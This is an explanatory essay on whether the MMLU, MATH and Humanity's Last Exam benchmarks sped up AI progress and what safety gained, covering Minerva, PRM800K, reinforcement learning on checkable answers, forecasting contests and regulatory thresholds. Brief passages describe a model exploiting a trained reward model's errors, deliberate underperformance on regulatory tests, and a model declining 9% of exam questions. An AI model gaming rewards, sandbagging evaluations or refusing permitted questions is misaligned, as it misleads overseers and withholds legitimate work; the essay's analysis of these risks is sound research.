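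The next best-supported explanation is that developers prefer internal tests. Interviews and system cards both support it, but on its own it doesn't fully explain why developers publish public capability scores alongside their private ones. Custom is also part of the reason. Fear of bad publicity has nearly as much support, mainly from the interviews and the decline in environmental reporting, but it ranks lower because some system cards report unfavorable results candidly.

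Difficulty of grading explains why developers report bias scores less readily than capability scores, but it is a weak explanation for refusal scores. Developers probably use fewer safety methods than tests mainly because of the burden of adopting the methods, but this doesn't explain which tests they report. The evidence that ranking sites influence reporting is thin, because the sites may be following developers' priorities. The explanation that public test sets become less useful with use has the least support, since this affects capability benchmarks too.

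## Did the capability benchmarks speed up AI development?

MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam are popular with developers, but that doesn't show that the benchmarks sped up AI development, because advertising a score doesn't improve a model. A benchmark could speed up development by giving researchers a target, supplying problems to train on, revealing what models do badly, or attracting investment through publicity.

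The evidence that a benchmark sped up AI development is strongest for MATH, because developers used its problems to train models as well as to test them. MATH probably brought progress in mathematical reasoning forward by weeks or months, not years, since developers could have used other problems instead. MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam have no training sets, so the argument that they sped up development depends on the other three routes, for which there is less evidence.

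### A target for researchers

When MATH came out in March 2021, the best model scored 6.9%. Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. It had 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, far fewer than the 10³⁵ that Hendrycks and colleagues had forecast a model would need to score 40%.

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe building Minerva by further training PaLM, a general language model, on mathematical web pages and scientific papers with the formulas kept intact. They did not explicitly train it on the MATH benchmark, but each test prompt included four solved examples from MATH's training set. They also used majority voting, which means they had the model solve each problem many times and took its most common final answer.

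The next table separates the effects of the extra training and the voting for the largest model. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 56.5 | 58.8 | 78.5 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics subjects | 58.7 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| Google's own university-level problems | 7.1 | 17.6 | 30.8 |

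MATH clearly helped Google measure the effect of the extra training. The training raised the largest model's MATH score by almost 25 points but its GSM8K score by only about two, so a team that had only GSM8K might have concluded that the new data did little for a model of that size. But Google could also have seen the benefit without MATH. The smaller, 62-billion-parameter version gained 19 points on GSM8K, and the largest model's score more than doubled on 272 problems that Google had collected from Massachusetts Institute of Technology courses.

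It is harder to show that Google built Minerva because MATH existed. In the Minerva paper, Lewkowycz and colleagues cite MATH and GSM8K as evidence that language models struggled with quantitative reasoning, which suggests both tests helped define the problem. OpenAI was also making progress, and its general-purpose model davinci-002 scored 19.1% on MATH in Google's tests, nearly three times the best result of 2021.

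Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts". They meant this as a reason to build safety benchmarks, but it applies just as well to mathematics benchmarks.

However, a higher score does not always mean faster progress. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares developers who tune their models for leaderboards to students "cramming for the exam". If a developer gains ten points this way, the benchmark has led it to waste effort and may even have slowed its progress. Minerva's gains reflected more than such tuning, since they carried over to problems that Google had collected itself.

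### MATH as training material

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the clearest evidence that a leading developer trained on MATH. According to the report, OpenAI added some, but not all, of the problems in the MATH and GSM8K training sets to GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. These problems made up a tiny fraction of the data. The report does not compare GPT-4 with a version trained without them, so it does not show how much they helped.

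OpenAI made much heavier use of MATH in a project on checking a model's reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of feedback for training a reward model, a model that scores another model's solutions. In outcome supervision, the reward model learns only whether a solution's final answer is right, while in process supervision it learns whether each step is right.

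For process supervision, OpenAI paid people to label the steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written for MATH problems. They produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes the resulting dataset, PRM800K, as one of the first large human-labelled datasets of its kind. The labels covered 12,000 problems, more than MATH's training set contained. The researchers therefore moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into training, leaving 500 for testing and about 96% of the benchmark as training material.

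MATH's answers made the labelling more efficient by letting a program find the solutions with a wrong final answer. From these, the researchers picked the ones that their current reward model rated most highly, since the model must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The finished reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities. A solution with four steps at 95% each scores 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If one step drops to 10%, the score falls to about 0.09. At test time, the first model writes many solutions to each problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The selected solutions were correct for 78.2% of the 500 remaining problems.

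Training on MATH with process supervision also improved the system's performance on questions from outside MATH, including science questions. On more than 200 questions from recent American exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the system answered 72.9% correctly with process supervision, compared with 63.8% with outcome supervision and 61.3% with majority voting.

Lightman and colleagues gave safety reasons for this work. People can follow a model's reasoning more easily when it consists of steps they have approved, and a model that learns only from final answers may learn bad reasoning that happens to give the right result. But the method also made the system better at mathematics, which is an example of how a safety project that uses a capability benchmark can advance capabilities.

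Outside the largest companies, researchers used MATH's problems to generate more. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (2024) describes 480,000 training examples that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from MATH's training problems, or 64 for each original problem. Trained on data of this kind, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 beat an early version of GPT-4 on MATH. A model trained on a mixture based on MATH and GSM8K also came second only to GPT-4 on a Hungarian school-leaving examination. These results are partly due to GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the solutions as well as the new problems.

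MATH was only a small part of other collections. *MAmmoTH* (2023) describes a training set of about 260,000 mathematical examples, of which about 14,000, or 5%, came from MATH. Half of these had solutions in words and half had solutions as computer programs. An older dataset, AQuA-RAT (2017), supplied about 100,000 examples.

### How a checkable answer becomes a reward

Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose between solutions. They called using it to improve the model that wrote the solutions "a natural next step". The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it.

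On a MATH problem, the reward can come from a few lines of code that compare the model's final answer with the official one. One problem from Lightman and colleagues concerns a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The model must find the numerator. If the numerator is x, then:

- x / (3x − 7) = 2/5
- 5x = 6x − 14
- x = 14

Suppose a model makes four attempts and answers 14 in two of them. The program gives a reward of 1 for an answer of 14 and 0 for anything else, so the average reward is 0.5.

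| What the model does | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the equation correctly | 14 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Forgets to double the 7 and writes 5x = 6x − 7 | 7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Makes a sign error in the last line | −14 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Guesses | 14 | 1 | +0.5 |

In a simple version of the method, training then changes the model's parameters in proportion to:

sum over attempts of (reward − average reward) × ∇ log p(attempt)

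Here p(attempt) is the probability the model gives to that attempt's text, and ∇ log p(attempt) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the attempt more likely. Attempts with above-average rewards therefore become more likely and the rest less likely. Over many thousands of problems, the model learns habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking its work, without anyone writing out solutions for it to copy.

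If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Good training problems are therefore ones that the model solves some of the time. Researchers can use MATH's difficulty ratings to choose such problems.

The method's main weakness is that the program checks only the answer, so the guess in the last row earns as much as the correct solution. Human labels for each step would catch the guess, but they are expensive. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), researchers have turned to automatic ways of producing step labels. In one of these, a model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Most continuations from "5x = 6x − 14" would reach 14, but few from "5x = 6x − 7" would. The answer key can therefore supply rewards for individual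 steps as well as whole solutions.

A program that only checks whether an answer is correct is also much harder to fool than a reward model. A reward model is itself trained, so the model it scores may learn to exploit its errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that step-level reward models bring back this problem, which automatic checks had removed.

In 2025, many research groups used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, often from MATH. This is probably MATH's most important contribution to capabilities, because the same method works wherever a program can check the result, including in much of programming. It is unclear how much MATH contributed to the leading commercial models, since their developers seldom list the problems they train on.

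### Information about weaknesses

Developers can learn from a low benchmark score that a model has a weakness, but not how to fix it. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the MATH benchmark, were right that larger models alone would not be enough to do well on it, but they expected new algorithms to make the difference. Lewkowycz and colleagues later said the main novelty of their model, Minerva, was its training data.

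Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to supply the missing data, with a collection of school exercises and computer-generated problems. In their tests, adding questions and answers from a mathematics website lowered one model's score from 6.2% to 6.0%. Google later got much better results from real mathematical writing, using larger models and far more text. A developer that followed the 2021 results too closely might have ignored this kind of data.

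Developers can also use their own tests to find weaknesses in their models. These tests suit their products better, and competitors can't see them. Public benchmarks are most useful to academic groups and smaller companies that can't afford to build their own, so they may help these groups catch up more than they help leading developers move ahead.

### Publicity and investment

A benchmark can also make progress visible to people who don't work in AI. Google's chief executive used an MMLU score to present Gemini as the first model to outperform human experts. A claim like that could persuade competitors to speed up and investors to spend more on AI, which would pay for more computing power and researchers.

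This route could matter more than the others, because investment affects every part of AI development, but it is also the hardest to trace to a particular test. Investors could see that ChatGPT was useful, and revenue gave them a more direct reason to invest than an exam score. The venture capitalist who compared public benchmarking to propaganda found it little help in choosing companies. One investor's experience is a reason to doubt that MMLU scores had a large effect on the market, though it does not rule one out.

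### What if MATH had not existed?

To say that MATH sped up AI development is to compare the real world with one in which Hendrycks and colleagues had not published it. In that world, researchers would still have had other problems to use:

- **GSM8K.** OpenAI published it later in 2021. Like MATH, it has checkable answers and a training set, with about 7,000 problems.
- **Public contest problems.** MATH's problems came from competitions that had run for decades, and many were already on the website Art of Problem Solving.
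- **Older datasets.** AQuA-RAT and MathQA, a related dataset from 2019, were larger than MATH but mostly contained simpler calculations.
- **Developers' own tests.** Google made its university-level test for the Minerva project from free course materials, with contractors to prepare the problems.

GSM8K was the most obvious substitute for MATH, but it is much easier and could not fully replace it. An early version of GPT-4 scored 94.7% on GSM8K and 52.6% on MATH, according to *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*. By 2023, developers therefore needed problems harder than GSM8K's to measure further improvement. They could have taken these from contests, but someone would have had to collect and sort them and write rules for recognising equivalent answers. Although that is a substantial project for a university group, it is a small one for a company that can afford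 to train GPT-4.

A simple calculation shows why the time needed to find a substitute matters. Let D be the delay before a substitute appears, and let s be the share of progress in mathematical reasoning during that time that depends on having such a dataset. Without MATH, progress during the delay runs at (1 − s) of its actual speed. When the substitute arrives, the field has made (1 − s) × D of progress instead of D, so it is behind by:

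speed-up from MATH = D − (1 − s) × D = s × D

The next table is illustrative. Nobody has measured s, and the values of 10% and 30% are assumptions.

| Delay before a substitute appears | Speed-up if s = 10% | Speed-up if s = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 days | 9 days |
| 6 months | 18 days | 55 days |
| 1 year | 37 days | 110 days |
| 2 years | 73 days | 219 days |

A delay of a year or less seems most plausible, because GSM8K came out within months of MATH and the contest problems were already public. On these assumptions, MATH sped up mathematical reasoning by between a few days and about four months. The effect on AI as a whole would be smaller, because mathematics is only one part of it.

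The calculation could overestimate or underestimate how much MATH sped up AI development. Without MATH, a substitute might have appeared sooner than the actual history suggests, because some researchers may have decided not to build a competition dataset once MATH existed. The formula also assumes that the field never makes up lost time, but a company that was behind in mathematics could have moved more people to it. The estimate would be too low if MATH helped researchers discover a general training method earlier, since the benefits would have spread well beyond mathematics. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the main reason to take that possibility seriously.

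The same reasoning suggests that MMLU had a smaller effect. It had no training set, so it could speed up progress mainly by serving as a target or through publicity. Developers already had other tests of language and knowledge, but none was as broad, so MMLU may have encouraged them to pursue general knowledge somewhat earlier than they otherwise would have.

### The dispute among safety researchers

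Safety researchers disagree about whether they should build capability benchmarks. In online discussions, sceptics say that measuring exactly how good a model is at machine-learning research would help a developer that wants to automate such research, because the results would show it where to improve, and they find the benefit to safety less obvious.

Defenders reply that developers are limited by computing power, data and ideas, not by a shortage of benchmarks, because companies already have private tests. They argue that another public benchmark hardly affects the speed of development but lets everyone else learn what the companies already know. They also argue that governments need measurements before they can restrict dangerous systems.

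Critics of Humanity's Last Exam have answered that benchmarks are central to progress in the field. For more than a decade, machine-learning researchers have improved their models by choosing a test and working to raise the score. One of these critics would prefer to leave the tests to capabilities researchers, but expects that someone else would build them if safety researchers didn't.

That concession shifts the dispute to how safety researchers should spend their time. If others would soon build a similar benchmark, a safety researcher who builds one does little harm but also adds little. The main loss is the time the researcher could have spent on safety problems that others neglect. Some defenders agree that building capability benchmarks is probably not the best use of a safety researcher's time.

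Both sides are more comfortable with tests of abilities that developers have little commercial reason to improve, such as helping terrorists. Such a test is unlikely to become a target, though some companies might still train on related biology and chemistry. A general test such as Humanity's Last Exam, or a test of AI research skills, measures abilities that every developer wants to improve. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk that developers will train on them, but developers can still aim to raise their published scores.

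### The Open Philanthropy survey

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had supported Hendrycks's studies, faced the same question in 2023, when it planned to fund benchmarks and other measurements of what AI models can do in the real world. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, expected the grants to make superhuman AI arrive sooner, because the measurements might demonstrate commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their models faster. Cotra thought that better public understanding would outweigh this harm, but worried about the unilateralist's curse, the risk that when many people could each take a harmful action, the one who most overestimates its benefits goes ahead.

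To check, Cotra asked 47 senior people who worked on reducing extreme risks from AI, and published the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023). An RFP, or request for proposals, is a call for grant applications. Thirty people replied:

| Overall view of the grants | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
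| Negative | 0 |

This is strong support, but when asked for their first instinct, only 16 of the 30 were positive, and 11 felt torn. Nate Soares, who answered "No idea", thought that tests might create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a test revealed a danger. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought that spending $5 million to train advanced models on game environments would be bad, while projects costing less than about $1 million were probably worthwhile.

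The survey doesn't show that benchmarks have little effect on the speed of AI development. In the email, Cotra told recipients to expect some acceleration, so those who answered positively thought the benefits outweighed it. Cotra also asked them to ignore whether the money could do more good elsewhere, an objection that still applies if benchmarks are easy to replace. The question was also about new tests of practical abilities, which may inform the public better than MMLU or MATH do.

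The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its call for benchmarks in July 2024 after awarding $25 million, and opened a new one for capability evaluations in February 2025. A forum post, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, criticised the programme for also funding people who were building AI agents, such as the company behind OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software. Max Nadeau, who presented the programme to applicants, had said that people who build a benchmark often have to do some work on a capable agent too, to show what existing models can do. Nadeau expected most of the effort to go into measurement, but building a benchmark can still advance capabilities before any developer has used it.

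### The researchers' own standard

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika set out a standard that others can use to judge the pair's own earlier benchmarks. They define a capabilities externality as an increase in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety work. Greater capability can make a system safer or more dangerous, so they advise safety researchers to measure this side effect and, if they want to be especially careful, to avoid it. One of the three principles in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts, is likewise that safety research should "avoid advancing capabilities in the name of safety".

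Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire to help researchers assess their own work. Four of its questions are about signs of capabilities externalities. They filled it in for five papers, but not for MMLU or MATH. The table applies the four questions to both benchmarks and, for comparison, includes their answers for one of the five papers, which is on adversarial training for image classifiers.

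| Question | MMLU | MATH | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | Yes, question answering | Yes, problem-solving | No |
| Does it help research towards general abilities such as reasoning? | Yes | Yes | No |
| In people, does general intelligence or education strongly predict the skill? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does any gain in safety come with, or from, a gain in capability? | Yes, through better knowledge of law and morality | Largely, if there is a gain | No |

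By this test, both benchmarks show clear signs of capabilities externalities. MATH does worse overall because it came with training problems and an invitation to find better algorithms. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, at least gives a safety reason for including law and morality.

Several defences are possible. The questionnaire appeared after both benchmarks, and under its instructions no single answer is decisive. It is meant to assess safety research, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues openly presented MATH as research on mathematical ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not object to capabilities research as such, and researchers need capability benchmarks to apply their standard, which involves measuring side effects on capabilities.

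These defences answer the charge of inconsistency better than the concern behind it. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study future risks, and replied that plenty of others were already doing so and that safety researchers could wait for the results and use them. The same could be said of MATH, because if OpenAI and Google would soon have assembled similar problems, Hendrycks's group could have let them do it.

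Humanity's Last Exam came out more than two years after the standard, so its timing doesn't excuse it. It was made harder to train on than MATH, but it still gave every developer a new score to raise.

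## What did safety gain from the capability benchmarks?

A benchmark that speeds up AI progress by a few weeks may still be worth building if it helps safety more than the speedup hurts it. MMLU, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam could have helped by showing how fast AI was advancing, by measuring how much safety methods reduce performance, by giving governments evidence and triggers for regulation, or by giving their authors influence.

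Researchers use capability benchmarks to measure how much safety methods reduce a model's capabilities, and results on MATH led some experts to correct their views about the pace of AI. Governments' scientific advisers cite all three kinds of score as evidence of progress, but the safeguards a model gets depend on tests of dangerous abilities. There is little evidence about the influence of the researchers who made the benchmarks.

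### The 2021 forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-author of both MMLU and MATH, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a test of recognising actions in videos called Something Something v2, and a safety benchmark that measures how well image classifiers withstand small malicious changes to pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes.

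| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Actual best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4 | 66.6 |

Forecasters also gave each score a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside their ranges. If the forecasters had judged their uncertainty well and the four results were independent, two or more misses would happen about one time in 20 (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.05).

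The size of the miss on MATH was partly luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google released on the day the forecasts fell due. The best score a day earlier was about 7%, which would have made the forecasters look too optimistic. But later results show that they had underestimated progress. In 2021 they predicted 21% on MATH for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, so models had passed the 2025 forecast two years early. This excludes Lightman and colleagues' 78.2%, because their reward model had trained on most of MATH's test problems.

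The contest changed Steinhardt's views even before the results came in. Steinhardt had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, and was surprised that the forecasters predicted scores above 50% by 2025. At least one person had been more sceptical still, telling the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. After the 2022 result, users of the forecasting site Metaculus cut their expected wait for an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from about ten years to seven. AI systems reached that level in 2025.

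Some people in online discussions doubted that the result justified a large change of mind. They pointed out that it rested on only a few data points, and that an earlier review of Metaculus forecasts had found weak evidence of the opposite error, with forecasters expecting more AI progress than occurred. In the talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*, Steinhardt (2022) discussed what people should and shouldn't conclude from the result.

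Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much closer. The actual MATH score was at the 41st percentile of the predicted range and the MMLU score at the 66th. Steinhardt had also written down the reasons for the forecasts and could check them afterward. They included most of the causes of that year's gain on MATH, such as better ways of getting models to reason in steps, but not that larger models would also train on more data.

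Other forecasters kept underestimating progress. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people about threats to humanity, and used MATH and MMLU among its short-term questions. Some participants were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events of many kinds. One participant cited the MATH result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what eventually happened:

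| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Domain experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

More recent forecasts have a mixed record. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For the hacking test Cybench, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a longer-range forecast, in which experts gave even odds that models would solve 75% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. Models have almost certainly passed that level already, since GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, according to QbitAI's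 "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!"

MATH and MMLU thus gave people a public way to find out that they were wrong about the speed of AI progress, and some changed their minds. It is less clear that this made anyone safer. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so we can't judge whose view of the larger risk to trust by how well they forecast MATH. The contest also gave weak evidence that safety in general was lagging. Resistance to attack was the only one of the four measures to fall short of its forecast, but it did so by less than four points and stayed within the forecasters' range.

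### Measuring the cost of a safety method

Developers are unlikely to adopt a safety method that badly damages a model. Researchers measure the damage by comparing the same model's scores on a capability benchmark with and without the method. Li and colleagues used MMLU this way to show that RMU did less damage than older unlearning methods.

Claude Fable 5 is a more recent example. As DeepLearning.AI reported, it declined 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and scored 53%. If each refusal counted as a wrong answer, the score is the share of questions the model answered multiplied by its accuracy on them:

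- 0.53 = 0.91 × accuracy on answered questions
- accuracy on answered questions = 0.53 / 0.91 ≈ 58%

If the declined questions were about as hard for the model as the rest, it would have scored about 58% without the safeguards, which means the safeguards lowered its score by about five points. The actual reduction could be anywhere from zero, if the model would have got every declined question wrong, to nine points, if it would have got them all right. Running the test with the safeguards off would show which is closer. The safeguards should affect customers who use Anthropic's own apps less, because an older model answers the requests that Fable 5 declines.

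Large benchmarks are better for this purpose because chance variation can hide a small loss on a smaller test. For a test with n questions and accuracy p, the standard error of the score is about √(p(1 − p)/n). At 57% accuracy, this is 0.4 points on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, but 2.2 points on a test with 500. Using the same questions before and after applying a safety method reduces the error further. Saturation also matters less here than for ranking new models. If a safety method lowered a leading model's MMLU score from 92% to 85%, the drop would still be detectable.

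However, exam questions miss some drawbacks of safety tools. An average score can hide a large loss in one subject, as it did with RMU. A model may also keep its exam score but become worse at long tasks, such as building software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filters on a model's inputs and outputs need extra computing power, which raises the cost of running the model without changing its answers to harmless questions.

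Measuring these costs is still the clearest safety use of the three benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also needed MMLU, MATH and ten other tests to calculate the capabilities score in their study of safetywashing. But both uses require only broad, reliable tests of ability. Once those exist, a harder test like Humanity's Last Exam adds less, except for models that already answer almost everything on the older ones.

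### The case for benchmarks in policy

A law that restricts powerful AI has to define "powerful", and a test score is one way to do so. Supporters of capability benchmarks also argue that, although many officials doubt AI will become important enough to need strict rules, these officials might agree now to rules that apply only if models reach a certain score. If models then reach that score when people worried about AI predicted they would, those people also gain credibility.

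Companies know much more about AI progress than the public does. Clark (2021) wrote in the newsletter *Import AI 240* that better tracking would narrow this gap and give governments evidence for their own assessments. Phan and colleagues likewise intended Humanity's Last Exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers.

Sceptics in online discussions doubt that officials can say in advance which benchmark result would change their minds. Evidence of rapid progress may also backfire, because people who see the scores and conclude that AI is powerful could invest in it rather than regulate it.

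### How official reports use the scores

Policymakers receive these scores through the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments with an advisory panel of experts from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) used Humanity's Last Exam for the first chart in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update between two annual editions. They wrote that models from early 2024 answered less than 5% of the questions correctly and the best models of August 2025 answered about 26%.

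The comparison shows real progress, but the exam excluded questions that existing models could answer, which makes those older models look weaker than they were. People can also misdate the starting score. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article about the update, put the figure of about 5% at the beginning of 2025, but OpenAI's o1 had already scored 8.0% by then. A common reference point is useful only if people also know how its makers chose the questions and when they tested each model.

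Bengio and colleagues warned more generally that models may have seen benchmark questions in training and that most benchmarks are only in English. In one study, some reasoning models' scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the other two benchmarks in a similar way. It cites scores of over 90% on MMLU and charts MATH scores from April 2023 to November 2025. But it also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Its discussion of what AI might do by 2030 relies heavily on a different measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which had been doubling about every seven months.

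It is harder to show that exam scores changed an official's decision. The scores may have helped persuade officials to take AI seriously, but officials could also use ChatGPT themselves, read about its effects on their constituents' jobs, or hear directly from the companies.

### Exam scores as legal triggers

European law comes closest to giving benchmark scores a formal role. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk", which places extra obligations on its developer, if it has "high impact capabilities". Regulators may judge these with "indicators and benchmarks". But the article also presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, benchmarks should supplement this threshold.

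A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* proposes how to do that. Regulators would combine four tests into one number, in much the same way as Ren and colleagues built their capabilities score:

- w₁ × MMLU-Pro + w₂ × GPQA Diamond + w₃ × MATH level 5 + w₄ × HumanEval

MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in MATH, and HumanEval tests programming. Principal component analysis would set the weights w₁ to w₄. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its result passed a threshold, which the enforcement authority would base on a reference model. A group of experts would oversee the choice of tests, and the authority would update the method every six months.

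Here too, saturation would matter less to a regulator than to developers. A regulator needs to know whether a model is above or below the threshold, not which of two leading models is better, so the tests have to distinguish between models near that level. A more serious problem is that a developer might deliberately do badly on the tests to avoid the extra obligations. The study discusses ways to prevent this. Using tests that developers also advertise might help, since a company could not easily report a low MMLU-Pro score to regulators and a high one to customers.

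The proposal is only advice. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the studies and expected them to inform later work under the act (JRC, 2025). The legal presumption is still based on computing power.

In the same set of reports, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend a more modest role for capability scores. Regulators would use them to screen models, requiring the most rigorous and expensive safety tests only for models that exceed a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. The safety tests would then measure the danger itself. Screening by capability makes sense for hazardous knowledge, which closely tracks general capability. It would work less well for honesty, since a model that scores low on MMLU can still be dishonest.

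Laws elsewhere use other criteria. South Korea's AI law applies special requirements to "high-impact" systems, a category that depends on use in critical sectors. California's SB 53 does not name any test.

### Developers' risk thresholds

Tests of dangerous abilities matter much more in developers' own safety frameworks. These frameworks list severe risks and describe what the company will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares 12 of them, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Eleven cover biological or chemical threats, and six cover the automation of AI research. The comparison lists no threshold on MMLU, MATH or Humanity's Last Exam.

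Two of the 12 companies explicitly tie their thresholds to benchmark scores. xAI uses public benchmarks that measure dangerous capabilities. Magic, a smaller company, sets thresholds on capability benchmarks and may respond to a model that crosses them by testing it for dangerous abilities. Magic's rule resembles the European proposal for a two-stage check, in which a general test serves as an early warning.

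In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because their dangerous-capability tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A high score on MMLU or MATH could not have justified the same decision, because neither measures whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. Hendrycks and colleagues contributed to this area of policy mainly through WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test, which they built as safety benchmarks.

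### Influence, funding and access

Well-known benchmarks could also have helped safety indirectly, by making their authors more influential. In the best-documented example, Steinhardt's contest helped him, a co-author of MATH and MMLU, reach people concerned with safety. But he was already a professor at a leading university, so his influence may not have come from the benchmarks.

Humanity's Last Exam also brought the Center for AI Safety wide attention. *Nature* published the paper on it, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and Bengio and colleagues presented its results to governments. This attention would count as a gain for safety only if it led to something else, such as a grant for safety research or a developer's agreement to adopt a safety tool.

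The order of events weakens two possible examples of a gain for safety. Open Philanthropy was already supporting Hendrycks when MMLU came out, so his fellowship can't have been a reward for the test's success. The exam's two makers also built MASK, which some developers adopted, but their relationship was older than the exam, since Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a senior author of the exam, had co-authored WMDP in 2024.

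Some researchers worked on both capability and safety benchmarks. The exam's organising team included Nathaniel Li, who was first author on the WMDP paper, and Richard Ren, who was first author on the safetywashing and MASK papers. Working on the exam may have given their safety work a larger audience, but it also took time they could have spent on that work. The exam's prizes totalled $500,000, twice as much as the SafeBench competition later awarded for new safety benchmarks.
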